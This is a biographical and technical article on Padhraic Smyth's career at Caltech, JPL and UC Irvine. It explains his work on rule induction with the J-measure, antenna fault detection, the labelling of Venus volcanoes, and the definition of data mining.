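# Padhraic Smyth: Career and Research in Machine Learning, from Caltech and JPL to UC Irvine

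## Education, posts and honours

Padhraic Smyth is an Irish computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He has been on the faculty of the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine, or UCI) since 1996, and is now Distinguished Professor of Computer Science and the first holder of the Hasso Plattner Endowed Chair in Artificial Intelligence. He has published over 200 papers, according to *Padhraic Smyth*, his biography on the UC Irvine website.

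Smyth entered the field in the mid-1980s, when commercial hopes for AI rested largely on hand-written rules. He later helped to make data mining, the search for useful and unforeseen structure in large data sets, a discipline, and co-wrote a textbook on it, *Principles of Data Mining*, with two colleagues. More recently he has worked with the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers on how well people judge the reliability of AI systems. His career covers a fair cross-section of machine learning over four decades, though his approach changed less than his subjects did. When UC Irvine announced his appointment to the Plattner chair, it described his work throughout that period as developing theories and algorithms for machine learning, with an emphasis on probability and statistics. Much of that work concerns how far to believe a conclusion, given the data or the expert it came from.

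### Ireland, Caltech and JPL

Smyth grew up in Kilmovee, County Mayo, Ireland. He earned a first-class honours degree in electronic engineering from University College Galway, now the University of Galway, in 1984. He then earned a master's degree (1985) and a doctorate (1988) in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In his doctoral thesis, he applied information theory, the mathematics of how much an observation reduces uncertainty, to programs that reason by rules.

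The thesis almost certainly dates from 1988, though some online references mistype the year as 1998. *SIGKDD 2009 Innovation Award Winner* (Grossman, 2009) and Smyth's own biography both give 1988, and by 1998 Smyth had already spent eight years in a research post and two on the Irvine faculty.

Smyth held a research post at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in Pasadena, from 1988 to 1996, working on problems such as finding volcanoes in images of Venus. His patents shifted from hardware to statistics. ExpertFile's *Padhraic Smyth*, a profile for journalists, lists two from 1989 for cross-connect switches, which route circuits in telecommunications networks, and one from 1995 for a statistical method of detecting faults in machinery and other systems that change over time.

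### Titles at UC Irvine

By 2009 Smyth was a full professor of computer science, with joint appointments in statistics and biomedical engineering. His current biography lists joint appointments in statistics and education.

Smyth has held two titles that UC Irvine gives to some of its full professors. The first was Chancellor's Professor. The university's nomination form, *Distinction Documentation Checklist*, reserves this title for full professors who have shown unusual academic merit and are highly likely to continue producing notable work. Smyth is now a Distinguished Professor. Murray, in *Michael Franz Earns Distinguished Professor Title*, describes this as the highest level of professorship at Irvine, for faculty whose scholarship over their whole careers has earned top national and international honours.

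Smyth was a Chancellor's Professor by January 2022, when UC Irvine (2022) used the title in announcing one of his fellowships. A news article of 4 December 2023, quoted by ExpertFile, still used that title. But the computing school already called him "Distinguished Professor" in its notice of another fellowship, which the awarding society had announced on 30 November 2023. Press offices can be slow to update titles, so he was probably promoted in the second half of 2023.

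In 2025 Smyth became the first holder of UC Irvine's Hasso Plattner Endowed Chair, a professorship supported by a permanent fund. UC Irvine (2025) announced on 13 March that SAP, the German business software company Plattner co-founded, had given $2 million for the chair. The fund pays for new undergraduate and graduate AI courses, new interdisciplinary research projects, links with industry and computing infrastructure. It also supports the holder's mentoring of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Smyth gave the inaugural public lecture on 3 June, and SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, presented him with the chair's medal (*Inaugural Hasso Plattner Endowed Chair Padhraic Smyth Speaks on AI*, 2025).

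Smyth already had links to SAP and Plattner. The biography lists SAP among the companies that have funded his research. He was also already co-director of a machine learning and data science research centre at Irvine named after the Hasso Plattner Institute, according to Murray in *Padhraic Smyth Named IEEE Fellow*. By September 2026 he was also vice-chair of the Department of Computer Science, according to his UC Irvine home page, *Padhraic Smyth*.

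### The Center and the Data Science Initiative

UC Irvine was known for machine learning before Smyth arrived. It hosted the field's international conference in 1987, and David Aha, then a doctoral student there, set up a public archive of data sets that researchers still use as the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. In 2007 Smyth became founding director of the university's Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems, which he ran until 2014.

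The UCI Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems links faculty and students from across the campus who study the foundations of machine learning or apply it in science, engineering and society. It holds a seminar series and lists among its members' projects ClimSim, a very large data set for combining machine learning with climate physics, and FRUIT, a method that uses language models to update encyclopedia articles when new evidence appears. During Smyth's directorship, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, awarded him and his colleagues two grants totaling $2.9 million. Of this, $1.6 million went to Smyth and David Newman for models that detect statistically significant changes in language use and citation patterns, according to UC Irvine's *UCI faculty awarded $2.9 million by national intelligence office* (2011).

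Smyth stayed on as associate director and still held that post when he took up the Plattner chair in 2025. In 2026 the UCI Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems announced that Judy Hoffman and Stephan Mandt were taking over as its directors.

He gave up the directorship in 2014 to run the UCI Data Science Initiative, which UC Irvine started on 1 July of that year under the sponsorship of its Provost. The UCI Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems described the Initiative's purpose as coordinating and linking the data science work of researchers and students across the campus. The Initiative was broader than the Center because it was also for scientists outside machine learning, such as ecologists and physicists, who had data and needed to learn how to handle it.

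Much of the UCI Data Science Initiative's work was teaching. It ran day-long short courses on data analysis software, open to people from any department, including four in the autumn of 2015. It also gave summer fellowships to doctoral students starting interdisciplinary projects, according to its announcement that year. In 2017 it held a two-day workshop on brain data in February and a climate science hackathon in April. The slides and example code from its workshops are free for anyone to use.

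The Initiative's most lasting product is probably the bachelor's programme in data science that it helped to create with the departments of statistics and computer science, which opened in the autumn of 2015. Orange County Business Journal's *UCI to Add Data Science Bachelor's* noted that Irvine was the first University of California campus to offer one. A year later the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose a team under Smyth as one of 16 to share $47 million for graduate training. Irvine received $2.9 million, according to UC Irvine's *UCI team awarded $2.9 million by NSF for graduate training* (2016). This award is separate from the intelligence grants of 2011, which also came to $2.9 million.

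Smyth's term as director ended in 2018. The heading of his ExpertFile profile and some other references still list him as director of the Initiative, although the biography in the ExpertFile profile gives the correct dates, 2014 to 2018. The statistician Babak Shahbaba succeeded him and set out to widen the Initiative's reach. Shahbaba won $1.5 million from the NSF, with a proposal that Smyth helped draft, for a three-year training programme that Irvine would run with California State University, Fullerton and Cypress College, a community college. UC Irvine's *Harnessing the Data Revolution* describes a plan for more than 120 students, with a summer bootcamp, weekly seminars and a joint research project. The Initiative has since moved to a new building for interdisciplinary science. Shahbaba's personal web page, *Babak Shahbaba*, still listed the directorship in May 2026.

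### Honours and service

Five professional bodies have honoured Smyth for his research as a whole. The first was SIGKDD, the data mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gave him its Innovation Award in 2009. The award recognises technical work that has been put into practice or has changed the direction of research. Earlier winners include the statisticians Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman. In the announcement, Grossman credits Smyth with contributions to both the theory and the application of probabilistic and statistical approaches to data mining. He lists applications to storm tracks over the Atlantic and Pacific, seasonal rainfall in the tropics, brain images, gene activity over time, the paths people take through websites, and readings from traffic sensors.

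Smyth later received four fellowships, including one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2010 and one from the ACM in 2013. He was one of eight new AAAI fellows worldwide that year, elected for significant contributions to the theory and practice of statistical machine learning, according to the UCI Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems' *Center Member Named Fellow of the Association for Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. The ACM elected him along with his Irvine colleague Rina Dechter, according to the center's *Two Center Members Elected as ACM Fellows*.

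Smyth's next fellowship was from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which cited him for distinguished contributions to machine learning, "particularly the development of statistical foundations and methodologies". The Center places his election in the 2021 class, while Smyth gives 2022 in the biography. Both dates are defensible, since UC Irvine announced the new fellows on 26 January 2022 and captioned their photographs "2022 fellows".

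A similar gap explains why the most recent fellowship appears under both 2023 and 2024. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) elevated 323 members to its class of 2024, but IEEE Computer Society (2023) published the names from computing on 30 November 2023. The IEEE elevated Smyth "for contributions to machine learning and data science". According to Murray, fewer than one in a thousand voting members become fellows each year. Murray quotes Smyth giving much of the credit to the students, staff and colleagues who had helped him at Irvine.

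The reasons given for the SIGKDD, AAAI and AAAS honours all mention statistics. The name of the field changes from data mining to machine learning to data science, probably more because of fashions in naming than any change in Smyth's work.

Smyth has also won prizes for single papers, most recently in 2026, when he, Gavin Kerrigan and Kai Nelson won the Best Paper Award at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics that had received over 2,100 submissions. Their method, EventFlow, forecasts when events such as aftershocks or hospital arrivals will happen. It uses flow matching, a technique that trains a neural network to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case plausible sequences of future event times. Its forecast error was 20 to 53 percent lower than that of standard benchmarks, according to UC Irvine's *Event Prediction Research Wins AI and Statistics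 AISTATS Conference Honor* (2026). Smyth credited Kerrigan and Nelson with leading the work. In 2024, Kerrigan and Giosue Migliorini, both doctoral students of Smyth's, won a student paper award at the same conference for extending flow matching to continuous functions, such as curves that vary over time.

Smyth had been general chair of that conference in 1997. He was later program chair, in charge of choosing the papers, for SIGKDD's conference in 2011 and for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2013. For the 2013 conference, he oversaw more than 200 reviewers, who accepted 73 of over 240 submissions, according to UCI Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems' *Professor Padhraic Smyth serves as Program Chair for UAI 2013 Conference*. In 2022 he was associate program chair of IJCAI, a general AI conference.

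Smyth has consulted for companies such as Samsung, Oracle and AT&T. His best-known role outside the university was as academic advisor to Netflix for the Netflix Prize, an open competition from 2006 to 2009 to improve the algorithms that recommend films to customers. The competition drew many academics to large data sets for the first time.

### Terms

A few terms recur throughout Smyth's research. A *classifier* is a program that assigns an item to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. It learns from examples with *labels*, which are the classes that a person or record has assigned to them. A *probabilistic model* describes how data arise and assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a classifier sorts 200 emails into spam and not spam, and reports 80% confidence in every decision.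 If 160 decisions are right, it is well calibrated on those emails. If only 130 are right, its accuracy is 65%, and it shows *overconfidence* of 15 percentage points. A person reading the program's answers is also overconfident if their confidence in an answer exceeds how often such answers are right.

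## Caltech and JPL: rules from data and fallible experts

In the mid-1980s, people building expert systems, programs that reason by if-then rules, usually got the rules by interviewing experts. In his Caltech thesis under Rodney Goodman, *The Application of Information Theory to Problems in Decision Tree Design*, Smyth (1988) proposed learning the rules from data instead. Interviews were slow, and people are bad at putting consistent probabilities on what they know. Organisations were also storing records faster than their staff could read them. Telephone networks, for example, already logged faults automatically. Smyth still wanted experts to organise the data and interpret the results. Where no records existed, experts could describe individual cases, from which a program could estimate the probabilities.

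### Decision trees as codes

The first half of the thesis is about decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of tests, each depending on the results so far. Programs usually built them greedily, choosing at every step the test that most reduced the uncertainty about the class, without looking further ahead. By 1988 engineers had applied such trees to thunderstorm forecasting and thyroid disease, but little theory explained why the method worked so well.

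Smyth and Goodman found an explanation in data compression. The answers along a path through the tree identify a class, much as dots and dashes identify a letter in Morse code, and a good tree, like a good code, keeps the average sequence short. Information theory measures what an answer tells you in bits, and a yes-or-no question gives one bit when both answers are equally likely. If the questions separate the classes perfectly, the value of a question depends only on how evenly it divides the cases. A 40–60 split, for example, gives 0.971 bits. The greedy method therefore picks the most even split available, as does Shannon–Fano coding, an early compression method.

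Shannon–Fano codes are not always the shortest possible, so greedy trees cannot always be the shortest either. This did not trouble Smyth, because the codes come close in practice and finding the best tree is computationally intractable for large problems. He also proved that as long as no class has a probability above two-thirds, some yes-or-no question would yield at least 0.918 bits, though the data may not contain the feature that answers it. Noise causes a far greater loss of information. If one case in ten goes down the wrong branch, the 40–60 question yields only 0.502 bits. Goodman and Smyth (1988) published the link with Shannon–Fano coding that September in *Decision Tree Design from a Communication Theory Standpoint*.

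Smyth nevertheless thought trees were too rigid for expert systems. A tree always starts with the same question, even if nobody knows the answer, whereas a set of rules can start from whatever facts are available.

### What a rule is worth

A program that looks for rules needs a way to score them, and accuracy is not enough. One of Smyth's examples was the rule that if an animal is a kangaroo, it does not drink beer. The rule is always right but useless, because hardly any animals drink beer. The rule that a blue animal is a bird might be right only 60% of the time, but you learn much more from it.

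One candidate for a score was the drop in uncertainty once the evidence is in. Smyth rejected it because of cases like the following. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of a conclusion from 0.1 to 0.9. Your belief has reversed, but you are exactly as uncertain as before, so the rule scores zero. He chose a measure of how far the evidence shifts the probabilities, which gives this rule about 2.5 bits. Multiplying it by how often the rule applies gives the J-measure:

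J = p(y) [ p(x|y) log2( p(x|y)/p(x) ) + (1 − p(x|y)) log2( (1 − p(x|y))/(1 − p(x)) ) ]

Here y is the evidence, x is the conclusion, p(x) is the overall probability of x, and p(x|y) is its probability when y holds. The first factor, p(y), is larger for rules that apply more often. Smyth treated it as a measure of simplicity, since every extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases. The factor in square brackets measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. It is zero when the evidence makes no difference and largest when the evidence makes an unlikely conclusion certain. The kangaroo rule scores almost nothing because p(x) was already close to 1.

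*An Information Theoretic Approach to Rule Induction from Databases* (Smyth and Goodman, 1992) illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary population of reptiles. Every 100 reptiles include 25 snakes in the desert, 10 snakes elsewhere, 15 legged reptiles in the desert and 50 legged reptiles elsewhere, so snakes make up 35% of the population. For the rule "desert, so snake", the calculation is 0.4 × [0.625 log2(0.625/0.35) + 0.375 log2(0.375/0.65)], or 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.09 bits.

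| Rule | Share of reptiles it applies to | Accuracy | Change of belief (bits) | J (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, so snake | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Desert and legless, so snake | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.379 |
| Legless, so snake | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.53 |

Adding "legless" to the first rule makes it apply less often, but the gain in accuracy far outweighs this. Dropping "desert" then makes the rule apply more often without reducing its accuracy, so the third rule is the best.

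### Searching for rules with ITRULE

Scoring every possible rule soon becomes impractical, since even ten yes-or-no attributes allow 196,820 rules. ITRULE, the algorithm that Smyth and Goodman built around the J-measure, keeps a list of the best rules found so far, and the user chooses how long the list is. Before adding conditions to a rule, it calculates the highest J that any narrower version could reach. This maximum is the larger of p(y) p(x|y) log2(1/p(x)) and p(y) (1 − p(x|y)) log2(1/(1 − p(x))).

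The best possible extra condition would keep all the desert snakes and exclude everything else in the desert. For the desert rule, this gives 0.4 × 0.625 × 1.51, or 0.379 bits, which is exactly what "legless" achieves. (The printed value is 0.3768, probably 0.3786 with two digits swapped.) If the worst rule on the list already scores 0.4, ITRULE can skip every narrower version of the desert rule. It still finds the best rules by J but checks far fewer candidates.

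In a test on 1984 congressional voting records, ITRULE examined the most new rules at three or four conditions per rule, and fewer beyond that, although the number of possible rules kept growing. Smyth and Goodman acknowledged that the bound would not help with purely random data, where every rule scores zero.

The rules were often obvious. The top rule in the voting data, that Republicans voted to freeze physicians' fees, was right 98% of the time. In data on 88 mutual funds, ITRULE found that growth-and-income funds tend to pay high dividends. Smyth and Goodman considered finding obvious rules a strength, since experts often forget to mention what seems obvious to them. ITRULE could also show what the data predicted poorly. No single rule identified funds with above-average returns with more than about 75% accuracy. One weakness was that ITRULE scored each rule separately, so a list of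 the ten best could contain several versions of the same discovery.

Smyth and Goodman also compared J with the measures in two other rule-finding programs, CN2 and PRISM, neither of which uses p(x). CN2 looks for rules that leave as little uncertainty as possible, and by that standard the kangaroo rule is perfect. Omitting p(x) matters less when every rule predicts the same attribute, as in CN2, because the starting probabilities are the same for every rule. ITRULE compares rules about different attributes, so it has to distinguish surprising conclusions from commonplace ones.

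J has its own drawback because it measures the size of a change in belief but not its direction. One of ITRULE's top rules for a chess endgame gives a certain arrangement of pieces a 0.79 probability of being safe. But 94.6% of all the positions are safe, so the arrangement raises the chance of a loss from 5.4% to 21%. Smyth and Goodman point this out, but a user who read only the rule and its probability could easily think the arrangement made a position safer.

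### Listening for faults in an antenna

At JPL, Smyth turned to diagnosing faults in the large dishes that NASA's Deep Space Network uses to communicate with spacecraft from California, Spain and Australia. The two Voyager probes transmit with only 20 watts each, so a dish that points slightly off target can lose data permanently. Even experts found the faults hard to diagnose, because the motors and gears that steer a dish are in a feedback loop, which makes it difficult to trace a symptom to its cause. Engineers also often had to investigate afterwards, when they could no longer reproduce the problem.

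In *Initial Results on Fault Diagnosis of DSN Antenna Control Assemblies* (1990), Smyth and Mellstrom first trained a neural network, a classifier made of layers of simple numerical units, to recognise simulated faults. In 1991 they moved to a real antenna in the Mojave Desert. *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems* describes how they switched faulty components in and out while sensors recorded motor currents, wind speed and other signals. They cut the recordings into four-second windows and summarised each by 12 numbers. The network used these numbers to estimate the probability of normal operation and of each known fault.

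They trained the network on 450 windows from early 1991 and tested it at the site in November on 596 more. It misclassified five windows (0.84%), all of them false alarms. Even this low error rate would give operators well over a hundred false alarms a day, because the network classifies a new window every four seconds.

Smyth and Mellstrom dealt with this by adding a hidden Markov model, which takes into account that faults are rare and usually last longer than four seconds. The "hidden" part is the antenna's true condition, which the sensors reveal only indirectly. For each new window, the program:

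1. takes the probabilities from the previous window and adjusts them for the chance that the antenna's condition has since changed;
2. multiplies each one by the strength of the new evidence, which it gets from the network;
3. rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The probabilities of moving between normal and faulty states come from what engineers know about the equipment. In *Hidden Markov Models for Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems*, a NASA-owned patent, Smyth (1995) assumes about one fault an hour, including brief glitches. The probability that a normal antenna stays normal for another four seconds is then 1 − 4/3600, or about 0.999. He sets the probability that a fault persists at 0.99.

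Suppose there is only one kind of fault, and the program puts the probability that the antenna is normal at 99.9%. A single window in which the network's output favours a fault by nine to one raises the probability of a fault only to about 2%, and it falls back if the following window looks normal. But if the network keeps giving the same output, the probability rises to 14%, then 60%, then 93% over the next three windows.

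With the Markov model, the error on the 596 windows fell to zero. A test of this size could not rule out a true error rate of about 0.5%, even if the windows were independent, which successive readings from one machine are not. Smoothing helps only if the underlying classifier is mostly right. Smyth also tried a simpler statistical classifier, which misjudged 34% of the windows with a short circuit in the control electronics. Adding the Markov model raised that to 43%, because it smoothed over correct classifications.

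### Faults that nobody had trained for

All of this assumed that the antenna would only have faults the network had seen. A large antenna can fail in thousands of ways, most of them too rare to include in training. Smyth and Mellstrom therefore retrained the network without one type of fault, then tested it on that fault. The network classified the new data as normal, with an even stronger response than it gave to the normal data in its training set, so an operator would have had no sign of the fault.

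The reason is that such a network learns where the boundary between the known classes runs, but not how far the examples of each class extend. A reading unlike anything in the training data still falls on one side of the boundary. With the type of unit Smyth and Mellstrom used, the output can even grow stronger as the reading moves further from the examples.

A density model instead estimates how likely a reading is given each class. It learns where the examples of each class cluster and assigns low probability to readings far from those clusters. When Smyth and Mellstrom gave such a model the same unfamiliar fault, the reading was much less likely under "normal" than the training data had been, so the model could flag it as belonging to none of the known classes. The model was about as accurate as the network on those classes, though in general density models are worse at telling similar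 classes apart, especially when each example consists of many measurements.

In 1993, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* combined the density model with the network, an idea he credited to Richard Lippmann. The density model estimated whether the antenna was in a known condition, and the network estimated which one. Everything else was classified as "unknown". When Smyth left various known faults out of the network's training, the combined system classified them as unknown every time. During one test it also reported an unknown condition for about two minutes when everything was supposedly normal. This looked like a false alarm until Smyth checked the sensor recordings and found real disturbances of unexplained origin.

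The unknown category needs an assumption about what unknown faults look like, and Smyth admitted that this problem has no proper solution. He assumed that any physically possible reading was equally likely, and that an unknown fault was at least as likely as any particular known one. Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, went further and built a monitor from normal data alone, so engineers did not have to break an antenna to collect examples of faults. JPL planned to install fault detectors of this general kind on its new antennas, starting in California in late 1994.

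### Volcanoes on Venus

Smyth knew which antenna components were faulty because he and his colleagues had switched them in, but nobody could check whether a feature labeled as a volcano on Venus really was one. The Magellan spacecraft had sent back over 30,000 radar images of the planet, more data than all earlier planetary missions combined. Geologists expected the images to show about a million small volcanoes, which would have taken one person around ten years to find by hand. Researchers at JPL and Caltech wanted a program to find them, but it had to learn from geologists' labels. The geologists disagreed with one another, and even the same geologist could mark different volcanoes in the same image on different days.

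In 1994 Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, measured how much this mattered. Four geologists labelled four images and marked 269 possible volcanoes between them. Instead of a simple yes or no, they sorted the sites into five types, and agreed with the researchers on how likely each type was to be a real volcano:

| Type | What is visible | Probability of a volcano |
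|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summit pit, a bright and dark pair of radar reflections, and a slope | 0.98 |
| 2 | Two of those three signs | 0.80 |
| 3 | No summit pit, but flanks or a circular outline | 0.60 |
| 4 | Only a summit pit | 0.50 |
| 5 | Nothing like a volcano | 0.00 |

The geologists could still choose the wrong type. To estimate how reliable each of them was, you would need to know the true types, but to estimate the true types you need to know whom to trust. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two. Smyth and colleagues applied it to a model of fallible observers that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published in 1979:

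1. Start with the labels as they are. If three geologists call a site type 4 and one calls it type 5, give type 4 a probability of 0.75 and type 5 a probability of 0.25.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct for now. Count how often each geologist gives each label to sites of each type, and how common each type is.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every site, so that a reliable geologist's label has more influence.
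4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For one site, the method gave a probability of 0.816 for type 4 and 0.184 for type 5. Type 4 means a 0.5 chance of a volcano and type 5 means none, so the chance of a volcano there is 0.816 × 0.5 + 0.184 × 0 = 0.408. For many sites the result was close to a majority vote, but for some no simple vote or average would have produced it. The method gave more weight to the two cautious geologists than to the two who marked volcanoes freely. It also revealed individual habits; for example, when one of the cautious pair chose type 3, the site was most likely type 2.

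Smyth and colleagues then scored the geologists and a volcano-finding program in two ways. The first treated every site on an agreed list as a definite volcano. The second allowed for doubt, so anyone who marked the site above was credited with 0.408 of a correct detection and 0.592 of a false alarm. They scored each geologist against estimates based on the other three, so that no geologist's own labels affected their score. Both the geologists and the program did worse under the second method, which showed that ignoring doubt in the labels had made them look better than they were. At low false-alarm rates, the program's performance fell more than the geologists' did. In a companion paper, *Automated analysis of radar imagery of Venus* (1994), Burl, Fayyad, Smyth and colleagues likewise found that a fair comparison depends on assessing that doubt properly.

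EM cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share. The model assumes that, given a site's true type, the geologists' mistakes are independent. But geologists with similar training, looking at the same blurred image, may well make the same mistake, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The values in the table were also the geologists' own judgements, so EM could correct how an individual used the five types, but not a shared misjudgement of how often a lone summit pit is really a volcano.

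## Data mining as a discipline, and the textbook

The Venus project was one of many in the mid-1990s in which data accumulated faster than anyone could read it. Wal-Mart was handling over 20 million transactions a day, and NASA expected its next Earth-observing satellites to produce about 50 gigabytes of images an hour. Statisticians, database engineers and machine learning researchers were working on the problem under different names. In 1996 Smyth, his Venus project colleague Usama Fayyad, and Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro of GTE Laboratories tried to give these groups a common vocabulary. They set it out in an article for AI Magazine, *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, and in *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery*, the opening chapter of *Advances in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, which they edited with Samy Uthurusamy.

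AI researchers mostly spoke of "knowledge discovery in databases", a phrase from 1989, while statisticians and business analysts spoke of "data mining". The editors used both terms in the volume's title, hoping to attract both groups.

### What counts as a discovery

Fayyad and colleagues defined knowledge discovery as "identifying valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". They also required the process to be non-trivial, meaning that it involved some search, so calculating the average income of a bank's borrowers would not qualify, even if useful.

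Their running example was a bank's record of 23 loans, showing each borrower's income and debt and whether the borrower had defaulted. One possible pattern was that people with incomes below a certain level default. The four conditions can be applied to this pattern at a hypothetical bank with many more records, where 20% of borrowers earning under $20,000 defaulted, compared with 5% of the rest.

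A valid pattern holds for new data with some degree of certainty. If about 20% of next year's low earners default too, the pattern is valid. If only 5% do, it was probably an accident of the first year's records. This pattern is harder to call novel, because any bank already knows that low earners default more often. It might still count as novel if the rate were well above what the bank expected.

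A pattern's usefulness depends on how much money the bank would gain by acting on it. If the bank loses $5,000 on a default and earns $500 on a good loan, refusing 100 low earners, 20 of whom would default, avoids $100,000 in losses and gives up $40,000 in profit. Refusing a group saves money only if more than one borrower in 11 would default, so a group's 8% default rate could be a valid pattern without being a reason to turn anyone away.

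The pattern is also easy to understand because it is a single cut-off on income. A neural network could draw a curved boundary through income and debt and might predict better, but a loan officer would struggle to explain refusals based on it.

In the article, Fayyad and colleagues conceded that novelty and understandability are much more subjective than accuracy or profit. They suggested combining all four into a score for how interesting a pattern is, and counting a pattern as knowledge if it scored above a threshold the user chose. They did not intend this as a philosophical definition of knowledge. Smyth's J-measure was an early score of this type, although it did not measure usefulness.

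### Mining as one step of nine

Fayyad and colleagues reserved "data mining" for the seventh of nine steps:

1. Learn about the subject and decide what the user wants to know.
2. Select the data.
3. Clean them, which includes deciding what to do about errors and gaps.
4. Reduce them to the most useful features.
5. Choose the task, such as classifying items or grouping similar ones.
6. Choose an algorithm.
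7. Run it to search for patterns.
8. Interpret the patterns, going back to an earlier step if necessary.
9. Use the results, and check whether they conflict with what people already believed.

Most research had focused on step 7, but they thought the other steps mattered at least as much. An algorithm will find patterns even in bad data, and error rates in some fields of the American census reportedly reached 20%.

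A project at Purdue University shows how much can depend on the earlier steps. American Scientist's *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (1999) describes how the Purdue group taught a program to recognise 12 types of land cover, such as tundra and wooded grassland, in satellite data. Three existing maps agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land, so the group trained the program only on places where all three agreed. The resulting decision tree had 120 questions and was right over 90% of the time. But the places where the maps agree are probably easier to classify. If the group also tested the tree there, it may be less accurate elsewhere, and improving the algorithm would not reveal the problem.

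People soon used "data mining" to mean the whole process as well as the one step.

### *Principles of Data Mining*

Smyth's textbook, published by MIT Press in 2001, had one author from each of the main fields involved. David Hand, of Imperial College London, was a statistician, used to asking how far a sample supports a conclusion. Heikki Mannila came from database research, where he had worked on fast ways of finding recurring combinations and sequences, such as bursts of alarms in telephone networks. Smyth brought expertise in machine learning and probabilistic models. Wolfskill (2001) pointed out in *Book Announcement* that disciplines had until then dealt with different parts of the subject independently.

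The authors defined data mining as the analysis of observational data, often in large quantities, "to find unsuspected relationships and to summarize the data in novel ways" that the owner of the data can understand and use. "Observational" means that the data did not come from an experiment. Glymour and colleagues (1997), who included Smyth, had already made the same distinction, leaving the design of experiments to statistics proper. Adams later used the authors' definition as one of two textbook definitions to open a discussion of the field in *Perspectives on data mining*.

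The definition covers both summaries and surprises, and the book treats them differently. A *model* is global, meaning that it describes the whole data set. A *pattern* is local and may concern only a few records. In a 1999 draft, Hand, Mannila and Smyth (1999), in *Principles of Data Mining*, illustrate a model with the number of weeks in a year in which people used a credit card at a supermarket. Most hardly ever did, but a smaller group did so nearly every week. One bell-shaped or lopsided curve cannot fit both groups, so the authors add two together:

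f(x) = p · λ₁ˣ e^(−λ₁) / x! + (1 − p) · λ₂^(52−x) e^(−λ₂) / (52 − x)!

Here f(x) is the probability that someone used the card in x weeks, and p is the share of people in the first group. λ₁ is the average number of weeks with a purchase in the first group, and λ₂ is the average number *without* one in the second. Both counts follow Poisson distributions, a standard way to describe how often an occasional event happens. One way to check such a model is to generate artificial customers from it and see whether they look like the real ones.

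A random sample is usually enough for fitting a global model. A sample of 10,000 cards from a million will still contain both groups. But if 20 stolen cards share an odd sequence of purchases, the sample will contain only 0.2 of them on average, so a program looking for local patterns may have to read every record.

### Taking an algorithm apart

The 1996 article divided data mining algorithms into three parts: the form of the model, the way of judging it and the method of search. The textbook has five, adding the task at the start and data management at the end. In the lecture slides *A Systematic Overview of Data Mining Algorithms*, Srihari applies the five-part scheme to CART, a standard program for building classification trees.

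Printing presses provide a concrete case. The printer RR Donnelley had trouble with "banding", in which grooves in a cylinder leave lines of ink across the page. Its engineers recorded 30 measurements on about 500 press runs, half with banding and half without, and built a decision tree from them. With CART, the five parts would be as follows:

| Part | What it settles | For the printing presses |
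|---|---|---|
| Task | What the analysis is for | Predict whether a run will have banding |
| Structure | The form of the model or pattern | A tree of questions about the 30 measurements |
| Score function | How good a given tree is | Errors on runs that played no part in building it |
| Search method | How the program looks for a good tree | Add the best question at each point, then prune |
| Data management | How the program stores and fetches data | Unspecified |

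The score and the search need the most care. A tree with enough questions could give each of the 500 runs its own branch, making no mistakes on those runs but probably many on the next 500. CART therefore grows a large tree and cuts it back, using *cross-validation* to decide how far. It might divide the runs into ten groups of 50, build a tree from nine groups, count the errors on the tenth, and repeat until it has tested on every group.

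Srihari points out that machine learning algorithms usually don't specify how to manage data. Data management hardly matters for 500 runs, which fit easily into a computer's memory, but with a billion records it can determine whether the program finishes.

At Donnelley the best single predictor of banding was the proportion of chrome in the plating solution. Banding always occurred when that proportion was very low. After the company acted on the tree's rules, cases of banding fell from 538 in 1989 to 37 in 1997, according to American Scientist, though other things in the plant may well have improved over those eight years.

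### Finding what isn't there

Statisticians had used "data mining" as an insult since the 1960s. They objected that anyone who searches long enough will find something, even in random numbers. If you test 10,000 worthless patterns, each with a one in 1,000 chance of looking significant by luck, you should expect ten false discoveries. Smyth and Goodman counted 196,820 rules for just ten yes-or-no attributes, and if you tested that many worthless rules the same way, you should expect about 197 false discoveries.

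In the best-known example, which was a joke, David Leinweber searched a United Nations disc of economic data on 140 countries for anything that moved with the American stock market. According to CBS News, butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of the variation in the S&P 500. In *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, Leinweber calls the exercise a "totally bogus application of data mining" and says he meant it as a warning.

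The result is less remarkable than it looks. With ten yearly figures, and on the usual statistical assumptions, about one in 840 unrelated series will match the market that closely. If the disc had ten farm products for each country, it would hold 1,400 series, and you would expect one or two of them to match the market as well as the butter did.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when you run more tests. The Bonferroni adjustment, which Fayyad and colleagues recommended, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep a 5% overall risk across 196,820 rules, each would have to pass a test that a rule with no real pattern behind it would pass by chance about once in four million times. This rejects most flukes, but also many real patterns that are weak.

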